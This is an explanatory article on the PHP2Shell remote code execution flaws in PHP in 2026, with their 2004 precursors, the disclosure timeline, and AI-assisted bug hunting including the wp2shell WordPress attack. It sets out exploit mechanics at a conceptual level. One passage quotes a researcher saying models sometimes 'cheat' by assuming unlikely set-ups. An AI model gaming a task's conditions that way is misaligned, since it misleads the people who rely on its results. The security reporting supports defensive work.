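# PHP2Shell: the critical PHP vulnerabilities that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found and PHP patched in October 2026

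## PHP, the two flaws and who was involved

PHP2Shell is the name for two critical security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of a large share of the world's websites. Either flaw could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. Researchers at three companies, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, found them with the help of AI models in August and September 2026 and reported them privately to PHP's developers. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October 2026, and PHP released its fix the next day, a day earlier than planned. Security agencies told organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The October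 fix was incomplete, and PHP completed it on 19 November while fixing six more critical flaws, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

### From a browser's request to a page

PHP runs on the server, not in the visitor's browser. Suppose a visitor fills in the contact form on a bakery's website and attaches a photo of a cake. The browser packs all of this into a request and sends it to the bakery's web server, a program such as Apache that receives requests and returns answers. The web server passes the request to PHP, which unpacks it, puts the form fields and the photo where the site's own code can find them, and only then runs that code, usually a script with a name like index.php. The bakery's developer may have written the script, or it may belong to a ready-made system such as WordPress. The script stores the message in a database and builds a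 thank-you page, which the web server sends back to the browser.

PHP unpacks the whole request before a script starts, so a careful developer's script can't reject suspicious input until after the unpacking. The security researcher AndrewMohawk (2026) explains in *Picking apart PHP2Shell* that both flaws can be triggered during that step, even if the script is empty. A bakery's website with no flaws in its own code could therefore still be open to attack.

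Site operators commonly run PHP in one of two ways. With mod_php, PHP runs inside Apache, so the same process receives the request and runs the PHP code. With PHP-FPM, PHP runs as a separate pool of processes, and the web server passes each request to one of them. Both set-ups use long-running processes called workers, which handle one request after another, and those requests may come from different people. PHP gives each request its own temporary memory and reclaims it when the request ends, but the worker keeps running and retains some of its data.

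PHP also has a memory limit, which caps how much memory one request may use and is normally set to 128 megabytes. It protects the server from scripts that are broken or use too much memory. If a script tries to load a 500-megabyte spreadsheet into memory, PHP stops the request with a fatal error. PHP2Shell comes from what PHP could leave behind when a fatal error like this one interrupted a request at certain moments.

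It could leave behind, among other things, the conditions for a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. For example, a worker might store a visitor's shopping basket in memory and save its address. When the visitor leaves, the worker releases the memory but keeps the address. If the next visitor's message is then stored at that address, the worker reads the message as if it were a basket. This usually causes a crash, but a carefully chosen message can do much more harm.

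### Two numbers and a score

A CVE number is a public identifier for a known vulnerability. It lets the developer who writes a fix, the hosting company that installs it and the agency that issues a warning be sure they are all talking about the same thing. In CVE-2026-109618, the middle part is a year and the last part a serial number. The PHP2Shell pair, as the PHP Foundation describes them in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), are:

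- CVE-2026-109618, "RCE via OOM corruption". A request reaches the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, and PHP later treats half-built internal data as though it were complete. (OOM stands for "out of memory".)
- CVE-2026-109619, "RCE via stale state". A fatal error leaves a worker holding the address of memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request makes the worker use it. This is the shopping-basket case.

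Both flaws allow remote code execution (RCE), which means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's computer over a network. For example, someone in another country could send a request that makes the bakery's server run a command to copy out the customer list. The attacks are unauthenticated, meaning that the attacker needs no login or account on the target.

Each number covers more than one bug. In *PHP2Shell*, Wiz researchers Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) describe four exploitable bugs under the two numbers and write that PHP's code contains other variants of the same pattern. The published accounts differ in how they group the bugs. Tzadik and colleagues list a bug in PHP's tracking of upload progress under 109618. AndrewMohawk puts upload progress under 109619, and so does Alexandre Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, in *What the PHP2Shell rumors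 got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The difference matters because switching off upload tracking helps against only one of the two flaws.

Both PHP2Shell flaws score 9.2 on version 4 of CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10 on which 9.0 and above is critical, as Constantin (2026) noted in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*. A flaw that only a logged-in administrator could exploit would score lower than the same flaw open to anyone. A score of 10.0 circulated during the leak, and Daubois corrected it.

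An individual site's exposure depended on its set-up, which the score doesn't measure. *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) reports that PHP's developers considered every installation that serves web requests vulnerable, with mod_php at the highest risk. The researchers had a complete attack on mod_php that worked with default settings, before any of the site's own code ran. The accounts of PHP-FPM don't quite agree. Daubois wrote on the day of the release that the people who reported 109618 had no complete exploit (a working attack) for it. The PHP Foundation wrote on the same day that researchers had confirmed remote code execution on PHP-FPM "through application-level code paths", and Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* mentions reliable exploits against both set-ups. These statements probably concern different routes of attack. The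 PHP-FPM attacks seem to depend on what a particular site's code does, which makes them narrower than an attack that works against an empty script.

PHP's developers and the three companies had planned a coordinated disclosure, in which finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready and then publish both together. This avoids giving attackers a head start, and releasing the fix on schedule lets site operators plan for it. The agreed period of secrecy, called the embargo, was to last until Thursday, 22 October. Companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly, which carry and filter traffic for other people's websites, used the time before then to prepare protections for customers who could not patch immediately.

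### What the attacker gets, and what is still in the way

An attacker who used PHP2Shell could run code "as the web server user", in Daubois's words. Every program on a server runs under an account that determines what the program is allowed to access. On many Linux machines, the web server's account is called www-data, and its permissions are deliberately limited.

Even this weak account can do whatever the website's own code can do, because that code runs under it. On the bakery's server, it can typically read the file that holds the database password and use the password to copy or alter the customer records. It can often also change the pages that visitors see. Tzadik and colleagues add that the memory of a PHP process may contain passwords, login tokens, certificates and the keys to other services, some of them from other people's requests.

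It cannot normally take over the whole machine, because that requires the administrator's account ("root" on Linux), which the operating system keeps separate. To gain administrator access, an attacker needs a second weakness, such as a careless configuration or a local privilege escalation flaw.

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced that an automated system had found 948 of these flaws in Linux in a single run and generated a patch for each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run's model use at $1.2 million, which is roughly $1,300 per flaw. The second barrier therefore gave some protection, but less than it seemed to, at least until maintainers had reviewed the patches and operators had installed them.

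The barrier matters a great deal to a hosting company with hundreds of customers on one machine. It does less for the bakery, because the web server's account could already reach the customer list, and the barrier mostly protects things an intruder wouldn't want. Wiz's researchers wrote that attackers could "take control of affected servers". PHP2Shell alone gave control of only the web server's account, though a business with one website might not notice the difference.

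### Where the 70 percent comes from

Most news reports of PHP2Shell gave a figure of about 70%. Wiz's headline described the flaws as "affecting 70% of the Internet". CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* says PHP powers "up to 70%" of the world's websites and web applications, and its full headline says the bug affects that share of websites. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, wrote "nearly 70%" and linked to the source, W3Techs, a firm that surveys which technologies websites use.

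W3Techs' *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026) put PHP's share on 28 July 2026 at 70.6 percent "of all the websites whose server-side programming language we know". The figure excludes the many sites that give no outward sign of the language they run on, though nearly everyone who repeats it leaves out that qualification. If PHP is easier to recognise from outside than other languages, its true share is lower.

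The survey also gives every website the same weight, so a neglected blog counts as much as a national newspaper. PHP is less dominant among busier sites. On 10 June, W3Techs (2026) put its share at 71.1 percent overall and 57.3 percent among the 1,000 highest-ranked sites.

The 70 percent figure is a rough upper limit on the share of sites with something to check, but a poor estimate of the share that an attacker could have broken into, because it ignores differences between sites. Sites on PHP-FPM were harder to attack than those on mod_php. Some sites were behind filters that blocked the known attacks, and from 21 October onwards more sites had the fix every hour.

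In early August, 62.5 percent of PHP sites ran version 8, 29.4 percent version 7 and 8.0 percent version 5, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026). PHP released its October fix in versions 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12, so the sites on versions 5 and 7, well over a third of the total, were too old to get it, as were those on 8.0 and 8.1. It is less clear whether anyone could attack these sites. Tzadik and colleagues write that at least one of the bugs is present in every version back to 5.4. Daubois agrees that the underlying mechanism is that old, but had not seen a working exploit on the old versions.

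### Who was involved

Calif is a security research firm that looks for flaws in widely used software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme that brings security researchers and OpenAI's models to open-source projects. OpenAI launched the programme in June 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Wiz is a cloud security company that Google owns.

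Two bodies that are easy to confuse received the reports. The PHP security team consists of the volunteers and paid developers who handle vulnerability reports for PHP itself. The PHP Foundation is a separate non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. Some of the same people work with both. Daubois, for example, joined the Foundation in July 2026 to help the security team with its reports.

Calif, whose researchers had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported first, on 11 August. OpenAI's own staff independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, which had used a Google model alongside OpenAI's, also reported independently, on 24 August. The account that spread fastest, in which an OpenAI model found the flaw, is therefore half right. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with identifying a critical flaw, Wiz with discovering both, and PHP's maintainers with leading the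 work on the fix. The maintainers already knew part of the problem. The PHP Foundation says a developer under contract to it had come across the first signs of CVE-2026-109618 in 2024, and PHP still had no fix for it when Calif's report arrived.

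## 2004 to 2024: early signs and a fix that stalled

Twenty years before the developer came across the memory problem in 2024, Stefan Esser, a researcher at the German security firm e-matters, found a flaw of the same kind. Esser explained in *PHP memory_limit remote vulnerability* (2004) that an outsider could run code on a PHP server by making PHP reach its memory limit at a moment when stopping was unsafe.

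### Esser's finding in 2004

Esser started from another researcher's June 2004 report that the Apache 2 web server accepted request headers of any size. Many people rated this a low risk. Esser saw that oversized headers could push PHP over its memory limit at points where PHP's developers had never expected a request to stop, and re-examined what PHP did at those points.

PHP keeps much of its data in internal tables. In 2004 each table held the address of a routine that PHP ran when it disposed of the table's contents. To set up a table, PHP reserved memory for it, then reserved more memory before writing in that address. If the second reservation hit the memory limit, PHP stopped and began cleaning up after the request. When it reached the unfinished table, it used whatever bytes were already in that memory as the address. An attacker who had filled that memory earlier in the same request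 could choose those bytes, and so choose what PHP ran next.

Esser found four places where this could happen:

- the file-upload code, though only on servers that still had the Apache bug
- a part of PHP that was exposed only if the operator had changed a particular setting
- the session code, which keeps track of a visitor from page to page. It was on by default, but an attacker could use it only if the site did.
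- register_globals, an old convenience feature that PHP had switched off by default. Esser reckoned that nearly all servers running older scripts had switched it back on.

Esser warned that other such places might exist in add-ons. The attack also required little data, because a form submission could consume a hundred times more memory than the attacker had to send.

Esser considered the flaw critical and withheld the exploit. Calif recalls that two commercial firms, CORE and Immunity, wrote private exploits and that otherwise only fakes circulated. (*Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) announced that Esser was joining Calif.) Calif's account may be incomplete, because the file archive Packet Storm (2004) lists an exploit for the flaw that Gyan Chawdhary posted that December. If it worked, withholding the exploit gave site operators about five months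 before a public one appeared.

PHP had released a corrected version by the time Esser published, a week after software distributors were told privately. Even with the fix, PHP still stopped partway through whatever it was running when a request hit the memory limit. For people who could not update, Esser suggested switching the limit off as a stopgap. Daubois points out that PHP's developers put the same advice first in their October 2026 notice for CVE-2026-109618.

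### Leftover files in 2019 and 2020

The next sign, bug 78876, looked much less alarming. A user reported it in PHP's public bug tracker on 28 November 2019 after sending a form containing a small file and then a text field of about two gigabytes. PHP counted the field's size in a variable too small for the number, so the count turned negative, and PHP misread it as an impossibly large amount of memory to allocate. The request failed, but the small file, which PHP had already saved to a temporary folder, stayed there.

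The user worried that somebody could repeat this until the disk was full. One of PHP's maintainers replied the next day that a failed memory request was "strictly speaking" not a crash, but that the leftover files might let an attacker take a server down. The demonstration also needed a server that accepted forms larger than two gigabytes. PHP merged a fix on 11 May 2020, which is probably why Calif dates the bug to 2020.

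Debian's *CVE-2019-11048*, the entry for this bug in the Linux distribution's security tracker, describes it more broadly. An overly long file name or field name could make PHP hit its memory limit and stop without cleaning up. In 2026, AndrewMohawk similarly triggered CVE-2026-109618 with a deliberately long field name in the same kind of form. According to the 2019 report, the contents of the target script did not matter, because PHP failed while it was still unpacking the request.

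The direct cause of bug 78876 was the undersized counter, and PHP fixed what the user had reported, so it would be unfair to call the bug an early report of PHP2Shell. But it did show that a request stopped by a memory failure could skip part of its clean-up. People on the bug page discussed files on disk but not what such a request might leave half-finished in memory.

### The 2024 audit

In 2024 the French security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source software, organised it, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it. The audit took 57 days, and Quarkslab delivered the first version of its report on 6 September 2024, according to *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025).

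PHP's developers and OSTIF agreed in advance on what the auditors would review, including PHP-FPM, the database driver, the cryptography functions and the code that unpacks forms and file uploads. The list did not include PHP's memory manager, which enforces the limit. Quarkslab made 27 findings, and heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* counts 17 of them as security issues. Six of the findings with published details concerned form uploads, and Quarkslab rated none of them above low. The auditors had therefore reviewed the code that PHP2Shell attacks would later use as their way in, but they did not report the memory problem there.

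According to the PHP Foundation, the bug turned up while its developer was fixing one of the findings from Quarkslab's audit. Calif says instead that the auditors themselves rediscovered it. The Foundation is better placed to know, and *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) also says that the audit report did not flag the bug.

It is less clear which finding the developer was fixing. Two stand out because Quarkslab removed their details from the report in February 2025 until PHP's developers could fix them. Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues (2025) describe those fixes as "complex and in progress", but CIRCL's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* reports that PHP's developers resolved every issue. According to heise online, one of the two is a memory fault in PHP's filter code. The Foundation does not draw a connection to PHP2Shell, though one seems plausible.

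The developer had noticed broadly the same problem as Esser, that an interrupted request could leave half-built data behind. Somebody worked out in theory how an attacker might use this, but no one found a concrete way to do it.

AndrewMohawk's reconstruction shows that turning the theory into an attack takes several more steps. The attacker has to make memory run out at one exact point. The unfinished piece has to contain bytes that the attacker chose, and PHP has to use that piece again during clean-up. The attacker also needs to know where things sit in that particular worker's memory. The defect could in principle be serious, but without a way to complete all these steps, the developers dealt first with other bugs whose harm was plain.

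### Several fixes, each with a cost

Members of the security team developed several competing approaches to fixing it. The Foundation names three kinds of drawback to these approaches but doesn't describe the designs, so the examples here are only illustrations.

Changes to PHP can break websites that depend on its existing behaviour, including how it fails. A shop might have code that runs after a fatal memory error to record what the customer was doing and show an apology page. If PHP changed when or how that error occurs, the code could stop working through no fault of the site's owner.

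Two possible fixes would give attackers new ways to crash a server. If PHP let a request exceed its memory limit until it reached a safe stopping point, an attacker could send many such requests at once and use up the machine's memory. Shutting down the whole worker immediately would avoid the corruption, but an attacker could shut down one worker after another.

The fix would have required changes to third-party extensions, which are add-ons, mostly written in C, that give PHP extra abilities such as processing images. Their developers had assumed that a request for memory either succeeds or never returns. If PHP began reporting failed requests, every extension would need new code to handle them, and one without it could itself crash or corrupt memory. Most of these developers don't work for PHP, and the security team thought that coordinating them all was impossible. It would also have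 meant explaining an unfixed flaw to many people.

The team decided by consensus, which was hard to reach because every option had definite drawbacks and the benefit was still hypothetical, so there was always a sound reason to object. The Foundation writes that the team "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Only a few core developers knew PHP's engine well enough to judge the options, and they had plenty of other work. The effort stalled, restarted and stalled again over months.

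In its statement of 21 October 2026, the Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since begun to move to majority decisions. A post-mortem followed. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported on 4 November that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years before it became public, and blamed long-standing technical debt. The Foundation's statement had already given the date, but not how few people knew. Keeping that number small is normal for an unfixed flaw, but it also limits who can help fix it.

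### Did PHP sit on a known hole?

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) gives the more accurate account, that the Foundation knew of one flaw and the team couldn't agree on a repair. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) makes the harshest charge, that officials "took no action" after 2024. That is wrong, and the same article quotes the Foundation on the fixes that the team had debated. The charge also applies only to CVE-2026-109618. The Foundation doesn't claim, and nobody has shown, that PHP's developers knew about CVE-2026-109619 in 2024.

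The bug was exploitable all along, but nobody knew how to exploit it. Calif says the problem was left unfixed because there was no proven exploit, which is the usual defence. Whittaker (2026) overstates this in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, writing that the 2024 bugs "couldn't be exploited".

The events of 2004 suggest that "no known attack" should have given little comfort. On 12 July that year, an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat wrote of Esser's flaw that in the default configuration "there are no known methods for exploiting this bug", as recorded in Bressers (2004), *CAN-2004-0594 PHP memory_limit issue*. Two days later, Esser's public list included the session code, which was on by default, and an attack through it needed only a site that used sessions. Red Hat was already preparing an update without waiting to find out whether the default configuration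 could be attacked, and issued it within the week.

By 2024, Esser's advisory had also been public for twenty years, and it described four routes from an unsafe stop to an attack. Somebody had already exploited in PHP the kind of failure that developers were theorising about in 2024. The few people with the skill to look for a route were the same ones who had no time to finish the fix, so it was weak evidence of safety that they had not found one.

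The team's fear of shipping the wrong fix was reasonable. In 2004, a working exploit had settled whether to act, and PHP could ship a correction in days. The fix PHP chose in 2026, which lets a request reach a safe point before it stops, touched 390 files by Daubois's count. It took ten weeks with the Foundation's security staff treating it as their top priority, and it was still incomplete.

David argues that PHP's funding is more to blame for the delay than the people involved. That seems mostly right, though the Foundation also blames the decision process, and even with more money the team would have had to decide which drawback to accept. It is unfair to say that they "sat on a known hole", because they spent months trying to close it. But they knew enough in 2024 to attempt a fix, and two years is a long time to leave a suspected memory flaw in code that handles almost every request.

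### How old the defects are

Whittaker puts the age of the flaws at "more than a decade". Other accounts give it as "since PHP 5" or 22 years. The figures differ mainly because the accounts are dating different things.

The 22-year figure counts from Esser's advisory in July 2004 and fits the underlying hazard, in which PHP stops a request while it is still building something. The hazard is at least that old, since Esser listed every version up to 4.3.7 as affected. "Since PHP 5" gives nearly the same age, because PHP 5.0 also came out in July 2004. Neither figure means the 2026 attacks would have worked in 2004.

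CVE-2026-109618 stems directly from that hazard. Daubois found the same abrupt exit in the memory manager of PHP 5.3, which dates from 2009, so this part of the defect is at least 17 years old. This doesn't show that the attack would have worked in 2009, since AndrewMohawk reconstructed it on PHP 8.5.

CVE-2026-109619 instead needs an address that a worker keeps after the request has ended. AndrewMohawk's attacks obtain one through upload-progress tracking, which PHP introduced in version 5.4 in 2012. That route is therefore at most 14 years old, whichever of the two CVE numbers it is filed under. This probably also explains why so many lists of affected versions begin at 5.4. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026), for example, gives the range as 5.4.0 to 8.5.11.

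The 21-year-old vulnerability in the title of Ryan A.'s article is a separate flaw in the unserialize() function. Calif published it in May 2026 as part of a series on bugs found with AI models, three months before its report on PHP2Shell.

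## Spring and summer 2026: AI models start finding flaws in web software

Calif's unserialize() flaw came out during a surge in reported vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record (The Decoder, *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 2026). The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model especially strong at security work. The timing suggests a link, but the count doesn't identify which flaws AI models found.

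### Calif's 21-year-old flaw in PHP

Calif had started publishing its own finds on 30 March in *MAD Bugs* (2026), short for "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs". Calif planned to run the series, which paired its researchers with leading AI models, until the end of April. It opened with flaws in two text editors, Vim and GNU Emacs, that could let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious file. Ryan A. described the PHP flaw in an article for the series on 1 May.

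The unserialize() function turns stored text back into data that PHP can use. An online shop might save a visitor's basket as a line of text and rebuild the basket from it on the next visit. If the shop keeps that text in the visitor's browser, the visitor can edit it and influence what PHP builds. Esser published the first use-after-free in this function in 2007, and researchers later found many more. In August 2017 PHP's developers decided to stop treating memory faults in unserialize() as security vulnerabilities, because they held that nobody should give it untrusted text. They would still fix the bugs, but they wouldn't assign them CVE numbers or treat them as urgent.

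Calif gave Anthropic's Claude about 20 old advisories on unserialize() and condensed them into a list of typical mistakes. The researchers then had the model look for the same mistakes in PHP 8.5.5, the latest release at the time. One notable result was a missing safeguard on one path through the function, which let PHP keep using the address of data it had already released. The two lines of code needed had been missing since 2005. PHP's developers fixed similar bugs one at a time in 2015 but did not fix this one.

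The researchers built two attacks. The first was for someone who could already run PHP code on the server, such as a customer of a shared hosting company. Hosting companies often disable the PHP functions that run system commands, and the attack bypassed that restriction in all ten test runs. The second worked over the network and took about 2,000 requests. As far as Calif knew, it was the first public remote attack on PHP 8 to use this type of memory fault.

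Even so, the remote attack was much less dangerous than PHP2Shell, because it depended on the website's own code. The site had to pass a visitor's text to unserialize(), which PHP's documentation warns against. It also had to contain code with an uncommon structure. Calif had not found such code in any real software and had to supply it for the demonstration. The bakery's website would almost certainly have been safe. PHP2Shell could work on mod_php even against an empty script. Calif later wrote that its spring research had found nothing in PHP that an attacker could exploit by default.

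Calif's search method was probably more important than the flaw. Calif used old advisories to give the model specific mistakes to look for, and published its search instructions so that others could use them. Its audit of PHP that summer also started from an old advisory, Esser's from 2004.

### wp2shell: a WordPress attack for $25

On 17 July 2026 WordPress released fixes for two flaws that were far more dangerous in practice. Combined in an attack called wp2shell, they let an outsider become an administrator of a standard WordPress site and then run code on its server. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes wp2shell as the first critical attack on WordPress's core in nearly a decade that needed no login. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.8. WordPress is written in PHP, but the flaws were in WordPress's own code.

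Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, found the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. In his account, *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Searchlight Cyber, 2026), Kues describes how he chose the target, gave the model the source code and adapted instructions that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. He also insisted on an attack that would work against a typical site without a login, because in his experience models sometimes "cheat" by assuming an unlikely set-up.

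The model worked on this for several hours, with up to four agents searching in parallel. It reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider insert their own commands into a site's database queries. Kues doubted the result, so he set up an ordinary WordPress site on another server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. It produced the address within a couple of minutes.

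Reading the database wasn't enough to take over the site, because WordPress stores passwords in a scrambled form. Kues asked whether the model could get further, and about four hours later it had a way to gain administrator access without a password. Kues spent the next day working out how the method worked and preparing a report for WordPress. He wrote that understanding the method took him much longer than the model had needed to build it.

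So the model did most of the technical work, including the part Kues found hardest to follow. Kues decided where to look and what would count as success, tested the claim on a real installation, and reported the flaw to people who could fix it.

Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* gives the total as just over ten hours, which is probably the six-hour minimum that Kues set for the first search plus the four hours for the second. The $25 is Kues's estimate of what half a week's usage was worth on a $200 subscription. It doesn't include his own time or the cost of other people's unsuccessful searches. But Kues says brokers pay $500,000 for an attack like this, so adding several days of an expert's wages would hardly change the comparison.

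The full attack worked only on versions of WordPress released since December 2025. Kues cites estimates of more than 500 million WordPress installations, but that figure includes older versions that were not at risk.

### Attacks within hours

17 July was a Friday, and Searchlight Cyber held back the details over the weekend to give site owners time to update. The attack did not stay secret for long, because anyone could compare the fixed code with the old code and work out what had been wrong. Calif and another security firm, Hacktron, each reproduced the full attack before other people's exploits appeared on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

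Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, saw the first suspicious probing at 23:29 UTC on the day of the release. The first clear attempt at SQL injection came 13 minutes later. On 21 July CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026).

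Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) confirmed that several attackers had broken into WordPress sites and installed hidden programs to keep their access. Wiz had not yet seen them steal data or move on to other systems. Some of the heavy scanning came from legitimate security firms, and Wiz removed one such scanner from its list of attackers' addresses.

WordPress sites can install updates automatically, and the WordPress security team forced the update on sites running affected versions. Wordfence still urged owners to check that it had worked. According to Wiz, 25 percent of organisations using WordPress had a vulnerable server exposed to the internet when the flaws became public, and 10 percent did a day later. The share with at least one vulnerable copy anywhere fell only from 60 to 50 percent. That share can fall slowly even if many copies are fixed, because an organisation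 is counted until it has updated every copy.

PHP has no equivalent of WordPress's forced updates. It usually comes with the operating system or from a hosting company, and the site's owner may not know which version is installed. InfoQ reported that when PHP released its own fix in October, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed. The bakery's WordPress site could have received the July fix automatically overnight, but somebody would have had to update the server's PHP in October.

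### The Mythos scan of PHP

By then PHP's own community was also using AI models. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, an organisation that funds open-source security work, and gave the developer Volker Dusch a six-month security post. Dusch described the early results in *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (The PHP Foundation, 2026). By late June the project had scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and nearly all the big frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for websites. It had reported hundreds of possible vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had published nearly a hundred fixes.

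Anthropic also helped one of those frameworks, Symfony, directly. It had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected projects, and its staff agreed to run a one-off analysis for Symfony. The model found 19 vulnerabilities in the framework and its page-building component, Twig.

PHP itself was a harder target. Dusch wrote that AI tools gave much poorer results on a language's engine, and that there had been little time so far to work on it. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. It is usually clear which data in a web framework comes from a stranger, but the same PHP function might handle a visitor's message on one site and only the owner's files on another. A model can find a script that makes PHP crash, but the crash is not a security flaw if an attacker would first have to put the script on the server, because anyone who can do that can already run code there.

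The Foundation nevertheless worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. Little about the scan is public. The Foundation mentioned it briefly in its October statement, and Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, wrote that access to Mythos came mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega. Neither source gives the scan's exact date, how much of PHP it covered or how many flaws it found.

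It evidently did not uncover the PHP2Shell attack. The Foundation said the full impact of the memory problem became clear only from the reports by Calif, OpenAI and Wiz. Mythos may have identified the underlying defect, which the security team had known about since 2024, without showing how to exploit it. Nobody involved has said whether it did.

This is weak evidence that Mythos was worse at finding bugs than the OpenAI models that later succeeded. Results depend heavily on what researchers ask a model to look for, how long they let it run and who checks its output, and none of this is known for the PHP scan. Alpha-Omega had also run Mythos-based scans on two projects of the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Apache web server. The results helped persuade the foundation to scan more of its software, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

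Mythos was not alone in missing the attack. Calif says its researchers expected to find nothing critical in PHP because "everyone and every lab" had already audited it extensively with AI. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that an AI audit with no serious findings was weak evidence that the code was secure.

### How PHP joined Patch the Planet

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 with Trail of Bits, a security research firm. Calif and HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports, joined as partners. The programme is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security effort, which also gives trusted defenders access to specialised models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*. More than 30 open-source projects had signed up at the launch. The first group included the programming languages Python and Go and the widely used data-transfer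 tool cURL. PHP was not among the projects OpenAI named.

Maintainers were already struggling with a flood of AI-written reports, and OpenAI said the programme should reduce that burden. Each engagement begins with a conversation about what the project needs. Security engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce what they find, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write fixes. The maintainers decide which fixes to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

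Trail of Bits offers each project it takes on a full week of an engineer's time and six months of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also provides credits for using its models in a project's own tools and conditional access to Codex Security, its product for finding and fixing flaws. Neither company lists a cash grant that could pay a maintainer to review the results.

In the first week, engineers proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37 of them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) concluded that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that confirming and fixing them was now harder. The firm's later totals support this. Although the programme was designed to deliver fixes, by early November the firm had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written fixes for 679, of which maintainers had accepted 472.

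One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the programme had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had been professionally audited the year before and had been through countless AI audits since. Trail of Bits chose the comment for a page promoting the programme, so the maintainer's experience may not be typical. Earlier audits of PHP had also missed serious flaws.

The PHP Foundation says that it got PHP into the programme. Calif says that OpenAI invited it to take part and that Calif's researchers picked PHP because so much depended on it. The researchers wanted the Foundation involved, so Esser, by then at Calif, put them in touch with Dusch, who accepted. Both accounts can be true if Calif proposed the audit and the Foundation agreed to it on PHP's behalf.

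Calif therefore carried out the first audit of PHP under the programme. Trail of Bits began its own audit later, so its standard week of engineering is a poor guide to what PHP received at the start. OpenAI also gave PHP's security team access to Daybreak Red, the highest tier of Daybreak, which it restricts to approved defenders. The team uses it to check whether reported attacks work and to group reports that share a cause. Daubois describes this access as part of OpenAI's support for open-source maintainers but doesn't link it specifically to Patch the Planet.

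Calif started work on PHP on 30 July, less than two weeks after it had reproduced wp2shell.

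## August and September 2026: Calif, OpenAI and Wiz find the flaws

By 1 August, two days into the audit, Calif's researchers had the beginnings of an attack. Over the next seven weeks, three companies reported related flaws to PHP's security team. Most of the dates below come from the PHP Foundation, but the date of the first find comes from Calif.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit of PHP |
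| About 1 August | Calif finds a way to run code on a WordPress site by making PHP run out of memory |
| 11 August | Ryan A. of Calif reports remote code execution to PHP. OpenAI's staff report the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its own findings |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further routes of attack |

PHP's developers had the first report for ten weeks before they released a fix, but some coverage made the period seem much shorter. The summary at the top of Constantin's article says researchers found the flaws "days before the fix was due", although the article itself dates Calif's find to August.

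### How Calif used Esser's old findings

OpenAI had brought Calif into Patch the Planet to help check reports, coordinate disclosure and carry out what OpenAI called "additional focused vulnerability discovery". Calif says its first results came after its researchers started "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", meaning Stefan Esser's 2004 discovery that stopping at the memory limit could be dangerous.

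They put these questions to GPT-5.6 Sol. If a researcher asks a model to look for security holes in PHP, it has to search the whole language for every kind of mistake. Asking what would go wrong if a request ran out of memory partway through a particular task makes the search far smaller, and Esser's advisory is a good reason to think the narrower search is worthwhile.

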